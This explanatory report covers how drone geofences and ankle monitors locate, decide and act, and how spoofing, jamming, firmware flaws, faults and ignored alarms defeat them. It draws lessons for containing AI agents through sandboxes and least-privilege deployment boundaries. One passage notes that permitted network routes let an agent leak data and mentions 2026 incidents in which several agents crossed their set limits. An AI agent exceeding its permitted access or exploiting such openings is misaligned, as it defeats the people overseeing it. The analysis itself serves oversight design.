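# How drone geofences and ankle monitors are defeated, and what that implies for containing AI agents

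## How location boundaries work and where they can fail

A geofence is a boundary drawn on a map that a device checks its own position against. Drone manufacturers use geofences to keep aircraft away from airports, prisons and power plants. The Chinese manufacturer DJI introduced no-fly zones in 2013. Courts and prison services apply much the same idea to people through electronic monitoring. A person on bail, probation or parole wears a tag, usually on the ankle, that reports whether they are at home during a curfew or have entered a forbidden area. England and Wales began to monitor curfews with radio tags in 1999 and began adding satellite tags in November 2018, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Technical note* (2026). In the United States, The Pew Charitable Trusts surveyed the makers of tracking devices and counted more than 125,000 in use on one day in 2015, up from about 53,000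 ten years earlier. Satellite tags accounted for all the growth.

Drone geofences and ankle monitors rely on a measured position, a stored rule, software and, nearly always, a person who acts on the result, rather than on a physical barrier.

### The drone geofence

A geofenced drone gets its latitude, longitude and altitude from an onboard satellite receiver, and software keeps comparing that position with a database of restricted places during the flight. *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd, 2021) describes the usual ways to test whether the drone is inside a restricted zone. If the zone is circular, the software calculates the drone's distance from the centre and treats the drone as inside if that distance is smaller than the radius. If the zone is irregular, the database stores it as a polygon, and the software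 draws a straight line from the drone in one direction and counts how many of the polygon's edges it crosses. An odd number means that the drone is inside.

A circular zone is quicker to compute but fits most sites badly. If it is larger than the site, it shuts drones out of places where they may lawfully fly, and if it is smaller, a drone can be over the site before the geofence responds. The calculation also doesn't check its inputs, so a wrong position or boundary produces a wrong answer with no sign of error.

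Depending on the design, a positive result triggers a hard block or a warning. A hard block prevents the drone from taking off, stops it at the edge of the zone or makes it land. A warning only tells the pilot. The European standard EN 4709-003, which iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series* reproduces in part, gives the two functions separate names. "Geo-awareness" alerts the pilot to a likely breach, while "geofencing", in this narrower sense, changes the aircraft's path without any action by the pilot. European rules make geofencing optional, but a drone that has it must still meet the geo-awareness requirement.

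The standard sets no reliability or availability requirement for geo-awareness, although the pilot must receive an alert if the function degrades or stops working. Its test procedure allows the pilot at least three seconds to react. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 45 metres in that time, so manufacturers must build in a margin before the border. *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) described how DJI's drones refused to enter many zones, but DJI (2025) announced that its last no-fly zones would become warnings.

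### The ankle tag

Ankle tags come in two main types. A radio-frequency tag transmits to a receiver in the wearer's home, which alerts a monitoring centre if it loses the signal during curfew hours. The system cannot locate the wearer once they are out of range. A satellite tag can, in principle, locate the wearer anywhere. *GPS Monitoring* (2024), a leaflet from CSOSA, the agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., explains how the tag works. An officer enters the wearer's permitted and forbidden areas, and the tag stores them. Satellites fix the tag's position, with Wi-Fi and mobile signals as a backup. The tag vibrates if the wearer enters a restricted area or misses a curfew.

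How quickly the supervising agency learns of a boundary crossing depends on whether tracking is active or passive. Under the National Institute of Justice's *Criminal Justice Offender Tracking System Standard* (2016), a voluntary US standard, an active system must be able to deliver a zone alert to the agency within four minutes, assuming the positioning and communication networks are working. A passive system stores the data and sends it later.

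An ankle tag measures only its own position, which is useful only while the tag is on the monitored person's leg. A drone does not have this problem because it is itself the thing the boundary is meant to stop. Tags therefore have a strap sensor, which sends an alert when the strap, case or signal appears to have been tampered with. The strap is meant to show that the tag is still attached, not to restrain the wearer, and the US standard requires that it can be severed in an emergency.

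The tag also can't physically stop anyone. Pew contrasts tracking devices with ignition interlocks, which can prevent a drunk driver from starting a car. CSOSA says GPS "can't prevent crime from occurring", though it can deter it.

Enforcement therefore depends on people, often in more than one organisation. In bail cases in England and Wales, a contractor fits the tag, monitors the data and reports any violation to the police, who decide what to do. The government's *Electronic Monitoring Court Bail Protocol* warns courts that "there is no immediate response" to non-compliance, because the information reaches the police after the event. US federal officers must investigate certain alerts at any hour, on average two or three a month for each person they supervise, but they do not follow anyone's movements in real time, according to U.S. Courts' *Federal Location Monitoring*.

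### Four steps, and what happens when one fails

Drone geofences and ankle monitors both work in four steps. *Locating* establishes where the drone or wearer is. *Deciding* compares that position with a stored rule. *Acting* turns the result into a hard block or an alarm. *Human response* is what a pilot, wearer, monitoring centre or officer does next. A working hard block doesn't need the last step, but a warning or an alarm does.

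A hobbyist might launch a camera drone in a park beside an aerodrome. If the receiver has no satellite fix, the software has no position to compare with the map. If the fix is good but the map omits the aerodrome's restriction, the software finds no conflict and shows no warning. If the map is right but the drone only warns, it keeps going until the pilot turns it back, which the pilot may not do. Map errors have been documented in Britain. In October 2023, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS) Geo-Awareness* (2023) reported that the airspace information in some manufacturers' systems differed from the official publication, which had contributed to a number of infringements by pilots who did not know they were in restricted airspace. The regulator advised pilots not to rely on the built-in maps alone. It also reminded operators that the law requires them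 to keep the zone data up to date, so an outdated map can be the fault of the operator as well as the manufacturer.

A tag's everyday failure is a flat battery. *Tagging* (2018), a handbook for wearers in England and Wales, tells them to charge a satellite tag for at least an hour a day. When the charge runs low, the box in the home displays an alert, the tag vibrates and staff may telephone. If the wearer still doesn't charge it, the tag stops producing positions and the monitoring centre has to work out why. The boundary can also fail when the battery is full, because an officer may have entered the wrong exclusion zone or the mobile link may drop before an alert gets through. If the alert arrives but nobody calls or visits, the wearer can move as freely as someone without a tag.

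### Six causes of breach

*Jamming* drowns out a positioning or communication signal so that the device can't use it. *Spoofing* makes the device or its overseer rely on a false signal or record. *Firmware* is the built-in software that runs a device, including its boundary checks. An *authorised opening* is a deliberate exception to the boundary, such as an unlock code or a permitted absence.

A *breach* is any crossing of a boundary without permission, whatever the cause. A *defeat* is a breach that someone achieves by deliberately disabling or deceiving the boundary mechanism. The US tagging standard has a similar term, "circumvention", which it defines by the intention behind the act.

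| Cause | On a drone | On an ankle tag | Step that fails | Is it a defeat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference with signals | Jamming or spoofing of satellite positioning | The same, or jamming of the mobile link | Locating or acting | Yes, if someone does it to get past the boundary |
| Alteration of the device | Modified firmware | Cut strap or modified firmware | Any of the first three | Yes, if deliberate |
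| Use of an authorised opening | Unlocking a zone without legal permission to fly there | Going elsewhere during an approved absence | Deciding | Only if deception is involved |
| Ignored warning | The pilot flies on | The wearer stays in the forbidden area | Human response | No |
| Fault | Outdated map, failed receiver | Flat battery, lost signal | Any of the first three | No, unless someone brings it about on purpose |
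| Alarm nobody acts on | No one follows up a report of the flight | No one follows up the alert | Human response | No |

Location boundaries need authorised exceptions to be workable. An airline, for example, may want to inspect its own fleet by drone. When DJI still blocked such flights, users could unlock some zones by registering a phone number and a credit card, as Leswing reported. People under home detention in the US federal system may leave for work, education, treatment, worship and court appearances if an officer has approved the absence beforehand, according to U.S. Courts' *How Location Monitoring Works*. But the device can check only whether an exception exists, not whether a flight or trip is the one it was granted for. A radio tag cannot even record where the wearer went during an approved absence.

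Location boundaries can fail because of many kinds of fault. According to Vagal and colleagues, a drone may enter restricted airspace because of imprecise zone definitions, failed satellite sensors, bad weather, or malfunctioning motors or controls. For tags, the College of Policing's *Electronic monitoring of offenders* (2017) draws on a review of 33 studies that found equipment malfunction, loss of signal or power, battery failure and poor communication between databases. According to the review, a prompt response to violations is also important to whether a programme works.

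When faults cause many false alarms, staff can start to discount real ones too. In Syracuse, New York, federal probation officers had grown wary of alerts caused by things like lost satellite signals, so they asked the monitoring company to contact them only about alerts lasting more than five minutes. They then missed 46 alerts from one suspect in nine weeks, as AP's *Some Electronic Monitoring Alarms Go Unchecked* reported. The tag had raised one of those alerts when it was removed, but the filter the officers had requested kept it from reaching them.

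Records often don't show which kind of event took place. On a Massachusetts list, *Global Positioning System Monitoring Alerts*, the alert "Bracelet Gone" covers both a wearer who has moved out of range of the tracking unit and a bracelet whose battery has died. The British government's guide *Electronic tags* calls a flat battery a "potential breach" of the wearer's conditions, even if the wearer never left the house. Counts of alerts or violations therefore don't measure how often wearers cross boundaries or defeat their monitors.

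GAO's *Pretrial Supervision* (2023), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found that the administrators of the federal courts did not fully collect data on the causes of urgent alerts, some of which came from failed satellite or mobile connections. The administrators began introducing a new case system in pilot districts in December 2025 and expect to finish in 2027. Officers using it must record a finding for every urgent tamper alert. They record verified tampering separately from accidental damage and medical needs, alerts that officers set off, environmental causes, and other violations such as moving the equipment without permission.

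### AI agents, sandboxes and deployment boundaries

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps with little human direction, for example by reading files, running programs or sending messages for a user. A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a sandbox that restricts it to specific directories (InfoQ, 2025), and a separate control limits the network addresses it can reach. Anthropic advises that a sandbox needs both, because an agent with open network access could send out what it reads. A *deployment boundary* is the set of systems, accounts and actions that an agent in use is permitted to touch, whether or not a sandbox enforces it. A shop might let an agent look up orders but not issue refunds. The usual principle for drawing this boundary is least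 privilege, giving the agent only the access its task requires. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) puts it first among ten principles for managing agents.

The four steps apply here too, although an agent has no position on a map. Locating means identifying what the agent is trying to reach, such as a file, network address or account. Deciding means comparing that target with a list of permissions. Acting means either refusing the request (a hard block) or notifying someone and perhaps asking for approval. In the human response, a person approves the request, investigates or shuts the agent down. Anthropic's documentation describes a weakness at this last step called "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they are approving. It also notes that isolation reduces the impact of a breach but does not eliminate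 the risk, because any permitted network route can still leak data the agent can read. Such a route is an authorised opening, like a drone's unlock code. Openings of this kind are part of the background to the incidents in 2026 in which several agents crossed the limits set for them.

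## What controlled tests of drones and ankle tags found

Researchers and government agencies have tried to defeat drones and ankle tags in trials where they knew the device's true position. This is the main advantage of a controlled test, because a supervising agency often can't tell a false position from a true one from an alert log. One successful attempt proves that a weakness exists, and repeated measurements can show how large an error is. But the testers choose the device, the place and the method, so their results can't show how often anyone exploits the weakness in ordinary use.

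### False satellite signals

For most of the history of satellite navigation, civilian signals carried no proof of their origin. A receiver that picked up a convincing imitation would calculate a wrong position and report it as correct. In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin demonstrated this on a small helicopter drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, in a test arranged with the US Department of Homeland Security. The drone was hovering under satellite guidance when the team's false signal led it to calculate that it was climbing. It descended to compensate, and a safety pilot had to take over before it hit the ground.

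Kerns, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys analysed the experiment in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (2014). They count a drone as "captured" once the spoofer can dictate the position and speed that its navigation system calculates. In the field they achieved only rudimentary control after capture, which suggests that pushing a drone off course is much easier than flying it to a chosen place. In 2013 the Texas group spoofed a 65-metre yacht in the Mediterranean with its owner's consent. The ship's instruments showed a false drift, and the crew steered off course by correcting for it.

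Neither demonstration involved a geofence, and neither included enough trials to give a failure rate. We can fairly safely infer that the results are relevant to geofences, because geofence software doesn't check the position it receives. The Texas team also took the role of an outsider attacking somebody else's drone. An owner who wants to fly into a restricted zone has physical access to the aircraft and may have easier options.

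Humphreys urged Congress in 2012 to require spoof-resistant navigation on heavier civilian drones. In July 2025 Europe's Galileo system began a service that lets suitable receivers check that navigation data came from its satellites. Older receivers can't use it, and it authenticates the data in the signal but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to work out its distance to the satellite. The 2012 result therefore no longer describes every receiver, but a drone with an unprotected receiver still has the same weakness.

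### Flaws in DJI's software

An owner can also attack the drone's firmware. Nico Schiller and colleagues, most of them at Ruhr University Bochum, analysed the security of three DJI drone models in their 2023 paper *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID*, and later reproduced their results on a fourth. As part of the work, they sent the drones' software large numbers of malformed commands and watched for crashes or other misbehaviour.

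The team found 16 vulnerabilities. Some could only make the drone stop working properly, while the most serious let an attacker run their own code on it. An attacker could trigger 14 of them through the operator's smartphone, and the team used this route to crash drones in mid-flight. According to the university's announcement, an attacker could also change a drone's serial number and override the mechanisms that kept it away from airports and prisons. This research comes much closer to testing geofencing than the Texas work, because it concerns the deciding and acting steps on a consumer drone.

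The team also decoded DroneID, the signal DJI drones use to broadcast their identity and position. It was unencrypted, so others could read the locations of the drone and its pilot.

The count of sixteen vulnerabilities can't be converted into a share of flights or a success rate for attempts. The researchers reported the flaws to DJI before publishing, and DJI fixed them, so the findings describe the firmware of that time. Two later changes have also made the flaws less important. US and European rules now require many drones to broadcast Remote ID, a signal that, like a number plate, is meant for others to read. Where DJI has replaced its hard blocks with warnings, a pilot no longer needs to alter the firmware to fly on.

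### Position errors and slow reactions

A geofence can also be in the wrong place without anyone attacking it. Vagal and colleagues measured errors caused by the shape of the boundary. They computed 1,309 geofences for an urban area in south-east England, comparing automatically drawn polygons with outlines that followed each site more closely. The closer outlines consistently fitted better, and in one example the polygon covered far more ground than the site itself. Human assessors had to judge the fit against known locations, which was slow, and the paper describes the results as initial. The closer outlines took one or two seconds longer to generate, but the test drone needed about 0.27 seconds to detect a violation with either method.

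*GPS-Triggered Adaptive Trajectory Control and SDR-Based RF Jamming for UAV Geofencing* (Azeem, Tareen and Ullah, 2026) describes a geofence designed not to depend on the drone's firmware. A ground station receives the drone's position, slows the drone as it nears the border and jams its control link if it crosses. At two test sites, satellite positions were precise to within two metres.

Delay mattered more. The system took 1.033 seconds to respond, almost entirely because the satellite receiver updated only once a second. At 50 metres a second, the highest speed in the simulations, a drone covers about 52 metres in that time. Precision is only how closely the readings agree with one another, so a spoofed position can be just as precise as a real one.

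The researchers reported that jamming disconnected the drone in 19 of 20 trials (95%) within 50 metres. The jammer was switched off in the remaining trial, so that trial doesn't show how often a working jammer fails. The paper describes four of the other trials individually, and in three of them the drone was on the ground.

The slowing-down part exists only in simulation so far. Inside a warning zone one kilometre deep, the commanded speed falls in proportion to the distance left:

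*speed = cruising speed × distance to the border ÷ 1 km*

A drone 500 metres from the border should therefore be flying at half its cruising speed. The simulated drones stopped at the border because the formula sets their commanded speed to zero there. This does not show that a real aircraft would stop in wind, or with firmware that ignored the command. The base station gets the position from a receiver on the drone, so it would still act on a false position. Azeem and colleagues list resistance to spoofing as future work.

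### California's comparison of two tags

California's corrections department was using ankle tags from 3M in one half of the state and from Satellite Tracking of People in the other, and it tested the two brands against each other. Paige St. John reported the results in the *Los Angeles Times* in March 2013.

The 3M tags' batteries died early, their cases cracked, their tamper alerts failed, and some reported positions were wrong by as much as three miles. Wearers could prevent tracking by shielding the tag or jamming its signal, or just by going into a building or a car. The department considered these faults serious enough to have parole agents replace every 3M tag between the area north of Los Angeles and the Oregon border with the competitor's product.

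The worst error was three miles, which is a poor guide to the usual error. The public also had little way to check the comparison. The department persuaded a judge to seal information about the failures, arguing that it could show offenders how to avoid tracking. Officials said the replacement tags had largely solved the problems, but they refused to release data showing how much the tags had helped. The test is good evidence that a large agency had been relying on tags that failed in several ways, but much weaker evidence that the other supplier's tags were hard to defeat.

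Both products are now old. 3M sold its tag business in 2017, while Satellite Tracking of People is still a supplier.

### The US standard for tags

California had no national standard to test against. GAO's *Electronic Monitoring* (2015) found that tracking devices still did not have to meet any standards as of October 2015. Agencies relied on their own field tests or on vendors' claims, according to GAO's *Tracking Criminals with GPS* (2016).

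The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, had convened a committee to write a standard in 2009. California's corrections department had a member on it. The Institute published the result in July 2016, after an independent laboratory had tried out the test methods. These are the standard's main tests of accuracy and tampering:

| What the laboratory does | What the tag must do to pass | Is the test compulsory? |
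|---|---|---|
| Cuts the strap | Record the event within 5 seconds and report it to the data centre within 3 minutes | Yes |
| Pulls the strap with a force of 245 newtons, about the weight of 25 kg | Stay attached and stretch by no more than 5%, or 10% for some strap designs; send an alert if a stronger pull detaches or overstretches it | Yes |
| Interrupts positioning or communication | Send an alert for lost location, and for communication lost for at least an hour | Yes |
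| Shields the tag for about 5 minutes | Send an alert once mobile contact returns | Only if the supplier claims the feature |
| Jams the satellite or mobile signal for about 5 minutes | Send an alert that identifies jamming | Only if the supplier claims the feature |
| Compares reported and true positions outdoors | Be within 10 metres 90% of the time | Yes |
| Does the same in a structure resembling a home | Be within 30 metres 90% of the time | Yes |

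If a tag of the tested model misses a requirement, the model fails, unless the requirement is for an average.

A tag can meet the standard without detecting jamming or shielding. It must still report that it has lost its position or its connection, but an officer could not tell from that alert whether the wearer had interfered with the tag or gone down to a basement. To pass the optional tests for jamming and shielding, a tag must raise an alarm when the laboratory jams or shields it, and must not raise the same alarm when the signal merely disappears. The National Institute of Justice's *The Role of Equipment Performance Standards in Correctional Settings* (2017) calls making these tests optional a compromise. Not every product could detect jamming and shielding, and the Institute wanted enough vendors to take part to keep prices down, while still giving manufacturers a reason to add these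 features to distinguish their products.

Even a tag that detects jamming may be unable to report it while the mobile signal is jammed. For this reason, the laboratory test starts the four-minute limit for an active system only when the tag leaves the test room. An agency might learn of the jamming only after it had ended. Until then, it would have to notice that the tag had stopped reporting.

The accuracy requirement also allows large errors. A tag that records its position every minute produces 1,440 readings a day. If it only just met the outdoor requirement, 144 of those could be wrong by more than 10 metres, with no limit on how far. The outdoor test is done with a clear view of the sky and good mobile coverage, which many wearers won't have. For someone who lives 20 metres from an exclusion zone, errors the standard permits could produce a false violation or hide a real one.

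The standard has no test for spoofing. It requires suppliers to encrypt and authenticate the data sent between the tag and the data centre, and to provide a way of detecting missing or altered location points stored on the device. Those measures protect the record only after the tag has calculated a position, so if a false satellite signal had corrupted the calculation, the system would encrypt and deliver a wrong position.

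The standard also limits how strong a strap can be, because it must be possible to cut the tag off within one minute in an emergency. Some agencies now ask for reinforced straps that are hard to cut. CJTEC's *Location Tracking Systems for Community Supervision*, a brief from a testing programme of the Institute, warns that these straps don't conform to the standard. At least one manufacturer supplies them separately and makes the agency acknowledge that a tag fitted with one no longer conforms.

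The draft requirements were not unusually lenient for their time. GAO compared them with the procurement and policy documents of nine agencies and found them at least as rigorous in 81% of cases, including the 31% in which the agency had no requirement of its own. They were less rigorous in 6%, and GAO could not decide about the rest.

### What suppliers claimed

While the Institute was finishing the standard, it commissioned a market survey from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Taylor, Kandaswamy and colleagues (2016) sent vendors a 61-item questionnaire for *Market Survey of Location-Based Offender Tracking Technologies*, and six replied. The researchers added what they could find on other vendors' websites, for a total of 16 products from 13 companies.

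Fourteen of the products had alerts for strap tampering and nine for case tampering. Only four had alerts for jamming or shielding, which helps to explain why the Institute made those tests optional. The true number may have been higher, since features that vendors left off their websites would not have been counted. Among the seven products with an accuracy figure, the claimed error averaged 15.6 feet (just under 5 metres) and ranged from about 2 to 10 metres.

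Taylor and colleagues recorded what vendors reported and did not test the devices. The most useful numbers were the hardest to get. One vendor objected that publishing its rates of false alarms and missed events could damage its reputation. Others worried about competitors, or about offenders learning how the technology worked. The survey therefore shows which protections were on sale around 2015 but gives little idea of how well they worked.

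BI (2025), a large US supplier, now advertises a tag that detects illegal jamming and loss of contact with the wearer's ankle. CJTEC cautions that alarms for blocked signals create more work for the officers who have to respond to them.

### Whether current tags are certified

Suppliers say that their tags meet the standard, but the two obvious US certification programmes to check don't list tags among the equipment they cover. In February 2017 the National Institute of Justice (NIJ) was still trying to set up a programme to test tags. One obstacle was that agencies often receive refurbished devices, whose quality is harder to control. NIJ's own certification programme covers bullet- and stab-resistant armour and police pistols, according to *About the Compliance Testing Program* by CJTTEC, the centre that administers the programme. The Safety Equipment Institute, a private certifier, tests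 handcuffs and bomb suits to NIJ standards, but its programme manual, *Section 32* (2018, revised November 2025), includes no standard for tags.

Buyers use the standard anyway. Under a purchasing agreement for US states awarded in June 2026, all tracking systems "must adhere" to it, according to NASPO ValuePoint's *Electronic Monitoring*. The agreement has eight suppliers, including BI and Satellite Tracking of People. The agreement's summary mentions certification only in connection with federal radio rules. BI says its tag complies with the Institute's standards, which may well be true, but this is the supplier's own statement.

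An agency that wants independent evidence may therefore have to run its own tests. CJTEC suggests testing a system's accuracy, battery life and alerts before signing a contract, in the places where officers will use it.

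## Drone flights recorded near airports, before and after the hard block was removed

Radio sensors near airports give a better estimate than controlled tests of how often drone pilots cross a boundary in ordinary use, because the pilots don't know they are being recorded. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida have run such sensors since 2018. For most of that time, DJI blocked its drones from flying in certain places around airports. In January 2025, DJI replaced those hard blocks with warnings in the United States, so the earlier flights can serve as a baseline for the later ones.

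### DJI's zones and their withdrawal

When DJI launched its geofencing system, called GEO, in 2013, few formal rules covered consumer drones. By 2018 the system had four kinds of zone, which Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, describe from DJI's own website:

| Zone | What the drone did | How the pilot could fly anyway |
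|---|---|---|
| Warning | Showed a message in the app | Simply carry on |
| Enhanced warning | Showed a message and restricted flight | Override the restriction in the app |
| Authorisation | Showed a message and restricted flight | Override it with a verified DJI account |
| Restricted | Refused to fly | Ask DJI to unlock the zone |

Only the restricted zone was a hard block that the pilot could not lift alone. In an enhanced warning zone, the pilot could dismiss the restriction on the spot.

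The restricted zone around an airport was originally a circle. Beyond it, the drone could fly only below a ceiling that started at 20 metres and rose with distance. AOPA, an association of US aircraft owners and pilots, found that these zones covered some areas needlessly and left others unprotected. In October 2018 DJI announced new shapes, including "bow ties" that protected runway approaches, according to AOPA's *Study finds drones flying into danger*. The sensor studies that tested the zones used data from earlier that year, so their results apply to the old circles.

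DJI began withdrawing the hard blocks in January 2024 in the UK and several EU countries, including Belgium, Germany and France. Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg followed in June, and the remaining EU countries in January 2025, according to DJI (2025). The US change took effect on 13 January 2025. DJI's apps now show the former restricted zones as enhanced warning zones, using data from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace. The pilot gets an alert and decides whether to fly. Owners had to connect the app to the internet and accept an update before the change reached their drones, so some drones probably kept the old blocks longer.

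In a second statement, DJI argued that GEO had always been a tool for education, not enforcement. It pointed out that regulators hold the pilot responsible for a flight and had not made geofencing compulsory. DJI also had practical reasons for removing the block. A pilot with instant FAA permission to fly near an airport could still have to wait for DJI's staff to review an unlock request, which was a particular problem for emergency services. DJI's maps also followed an international template for airports that did not always match the FAA's airspace. The company said the European change had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but it gave no figures.

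The claim about education doesn't fit well with how the system worked, since DJI's website had described zones that "prohibit flight" around airports, power plants and prisons. But DJI had also said the purpose was to stop pilots from entering restricted airspace unintentionally. A warning may be enough for a pilot who doesn't know about a restriction, and a determined pilot could get an unlock under false pretences or buy another brand. The hard block therefore mattered most for pilots who would ignore a warning but wouldn't make the effort to get past a block. The effect of removing it depends largely on how many such pilots there are.

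Critics expected many drone flights near airports after DJI removed the hard block. Tom Adams of DroneShield predicted an increase in drone incidents and said that DJI had "just removed a couple of steps to make it easier", as quoted in Commercial UAV News' *Dedrone's Mary-Lou Smulders Discusses the Impact of DJI's Geofencing Decision*. Commercial UAV News' *Why DJI's Decision to Stop Geofencing Hurts the NFL* argues that stadiums became harder to protect, because DJI makes an estimated 70% to 80% of US consumer drones. DroneShield and Dedrone both sell drone detection, so they have a commercial interest in such warnings. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), an FAA-funded study by university researchers, also predicted more incursions, but without flight data from after the change.

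### The Tampa count

The best-known evidence that blocks work and warnings don't comes from Tampa, Florida. For 19 days in February and March 2018, Wallace and colleagues kept an AeroScope, DJI's own drone detector, on the roof of a commercial building. It picked up the radio link between DJI drones and their controllers and logged each drone's model, position and height. After removing unusable logs, they had 258 detections of 77 drones.

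Of the 258 detections, none was in a restricted zone, two were in authorisation zones, 129 were in enhanced warning zones and 227 were in warning zones. Some detections are counted more than once because the zones overlapped. The researchers concluded that geofencing is effective only if it restricts the flight in some way.

That may be right, but the zero is hard to interpret without knowing how many drones would have flown in the restricted zones if nothing had stopped them. The study maps the zones without giving their area or an expected number of flights. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. More than 95% of the detections were within six miles of the sensor, in a circle of about 113 square miles. If pilots flew equally often everywhere in that circle, then over the 19 days:

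*expected detections = 2.2 × square miles of restricted zone*

According to AOPA, DJI's circle passed through both ends of an airport's longest runway. For a two-mile runway, the circle would cover about 3.1 square miles, and without a block the sensor should have logged about seven detections there. Zero detections would be very unlikely by chance. But the same drones appeared repeatedly, often because the sensor had lost and regained the signal during one flight. Counting each drone once reduces the expected number to about two, and zero would then occur by chance about one time in eight.

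Pilots also flew more often in some places than others. About 38% of the detections were near single-family houses, and the researchers thought it reasonable to assume that people were flying near their own homes. Few people live beside a runway, so the expected number of detections in the restricted zones may have been even lower.

There is also weak evidence that few pilots tried to take off in restricted zones. The sensor could log a drone that was switched on but not flying, and 50 of the 258 logs gave a maximum height of zero. It might therefore have logged a drone that was blocked from taking off in a restricted zone, but it recorded no such case. The evidence is weak because buildings can hide a drone on the ground from the sensor, and the researchers had to discard 50 other logs that had no location.

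The evidence that warnings failed has a similar gap. A warning zone that covers most of a city will contain most of the city's flights even if the warning persuades some pilots not to fly, and the sensor couldn't count those pilots. Many of the flights in warning zones may also have been legal. Wallace and colleagues counted 93 potential violations of the federal drone rules: 47 for flying too high, 42 for flying in the dark and only four for entering controlled airspace. The study does show that many pilots fly despite a warning. If the software was working as designed, the pilots behind the 129 detections in enhanced warning zones had each dismissed a restriction first.

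DJI had drawn small warning circles around three heliports in downtown Tampa, but the circles were not always centred on the landing pads. A drone could get close to a helicopter before the drone's operator received the warning.

The sensor could not detect other manufacturers' drones, which made up an estimated 28% of the market. These drones would have been the ideal comparison group because they flew over the same city without DJI's blocks. If they had entered the restricted zones while DJI's drones stayed out, that would have been strong evidence that the block worked. The sensor would also have missed any DJI drone altered to hide its signal, and the owner of such a drone is more likely than most to want to enter a restricted zone.

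### Flights inside blocked zones at Daytona Beach

The team recorded no flights in restricted zones at Tampa, but did at its other site that spring. In May 2018 the researchers ran an AeroScope for 13 days near Daytona Beach International Airport and recorded 190 flights with a usable location. *On the Lookout* (Werfelman, 2018) reports that 12 of them (6.3%) were in restricted zones and 7.4% were in authorisation zones.

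Some of the 12 pilots may have had an unlock code from DJI. The data also suggested that the geofence had kept two of the drones near the airport on the ground, although the sensor had logged them. Ryan Wallace, who led the study, told AOPA "we just don't know" how the others were able to fly. The team also did not check whether the pilots had the written FAA authorisation then required for flights there, and some may well have had it. When ASSURE studied the same airfield six years later, the traffic beside it included student training flights and surveys of a construction site.

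The researchers still saw "sizable reductions" in drone activity in the more restrictive zones. But those zones may also have been smaller, and a smaller zone will contain fewer flights even if the software has no effect. About 125 of the flights were inside the airport's controlled airspace, which typically has a radius of five nautical miles and an area of roughly 104 square miles. If those flights were spread evenly, about four would fall inside a circle two miles across, which is about the length of Daytona Beach's longest runway. The sensor found 12 in restricted zones. Other airfields nearby may account for some of those, and the numbers are small, so this doesn't prove that the block failed. But the Daytona Beach figures offer little support for the idea that the block kept pilots out.

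A block can also be too small to prevent the most dangerous flights. Researchers identified 24 occasions near Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport between August 2018 and July 2021 when a drone came within 500 feet of a piloted aircraft. All 24 took place while DJI's US blocks were still in force. Most were within 1.5 miles of a runway approach or departure zone, according to General Aviation News' *Researchers study near misses between airplanes and drones* (2023). The researchers recommended extending the no-drone area beyond the riskiest runways from about one mile to 3.5 miles.

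### Flights with no matching authorisation

A pilot flying in one of DJI's zones may have permission, so later studies compared flights with official approvals. Since 2018 the FAA has approved many flights near airports almost instantly through LAANC (Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability). The FAA divides the airspace around each airport into grid squares, each with a maximum height, and pilots request one or more squares for a set time.

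Wallace, Robbins and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating LAANC Utilization & Compliance for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, recorded 271 DJI flights around Daytona Beach's airport over 30 days in August and September 2019. They could match only 19, or 7%, to an approval for the same square and time. Some of the other flights may still have been approved, because a pilot might have had a wide-area approval or a separate waiver, or might have taken off from a neighbouring square. *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval*, Embry-Riddle's announcement of the study, nevertheless treats them as unapproved. Recreational pilots had gained access to LAANC only about three weeks before the study began, and the researchers thought some were still following an older rule that only required them to notify nearby airports.

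The matching could also count unauthorised flights as authorised. LAANC approvals don't identify a particular drone, so the researchers treated any flight in an approved square during the approved time as authorised, even if the approval belonged to someone else.

ASSURE repeated the comparison at three airports in 2023 and 2024 with receivers that picked up drones' Remote ID broadcasts. One of its results needs correcting. For Columbus, Indiana, the text gives 409 flights, of which 33 (19%) matched an approval and 333 did not. Those two numbers add up to only 366, and 33 is 8% of 409. Subtracting 333 from 409 leaves 76, which is 19%, and the accompanying chart also shows 19%. The "33" is therefore probably a slip for 76, the number in this table:

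| Airport and period | Flights | Matched to an approval | Above the square's maximum height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona Beach, August–September 2019 | 271 | 19 (7%) | 34% |
| Daytona Beach, February–August 2024 | 335 | 179 (53%) | 48% |
| Terre Haute, Indiana, 2023–24 | 376 | 121 (32%) | 26% |
| Columbus, Indiana, 2023–24 | 409 | 76 (19%), corrected | 53% |

About a third of the flights in ASSURE's study matched an approval. The drone software company Aloft estimated a similar share, 20% to 30%, for flights around the Dulles and Las Vegas airports. It obtained counts of drone flights there and estimated the number of approvals from its own customers' requests and its market share. The authorised share fell over time at Dulles and rose at Las Vegas.

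Some of the rise from 7% to 53% at Daytona Beach may be a real improvement. Pilots there obtained 3,344 approvals between November 2023 and November 2024, or about 257 a month, compared with 94 during the 30 days of the 2019 study. But more approvals make it more likely that an unapproved flight will match one by accident. The two studies also used different sensors. The AeroScope could detect DJI drones whether or not their owners followed the rules, while a Remote ID receiver detects only drones that are broadcasting, and owners who comply with one rule are probably more likely to comply with another.

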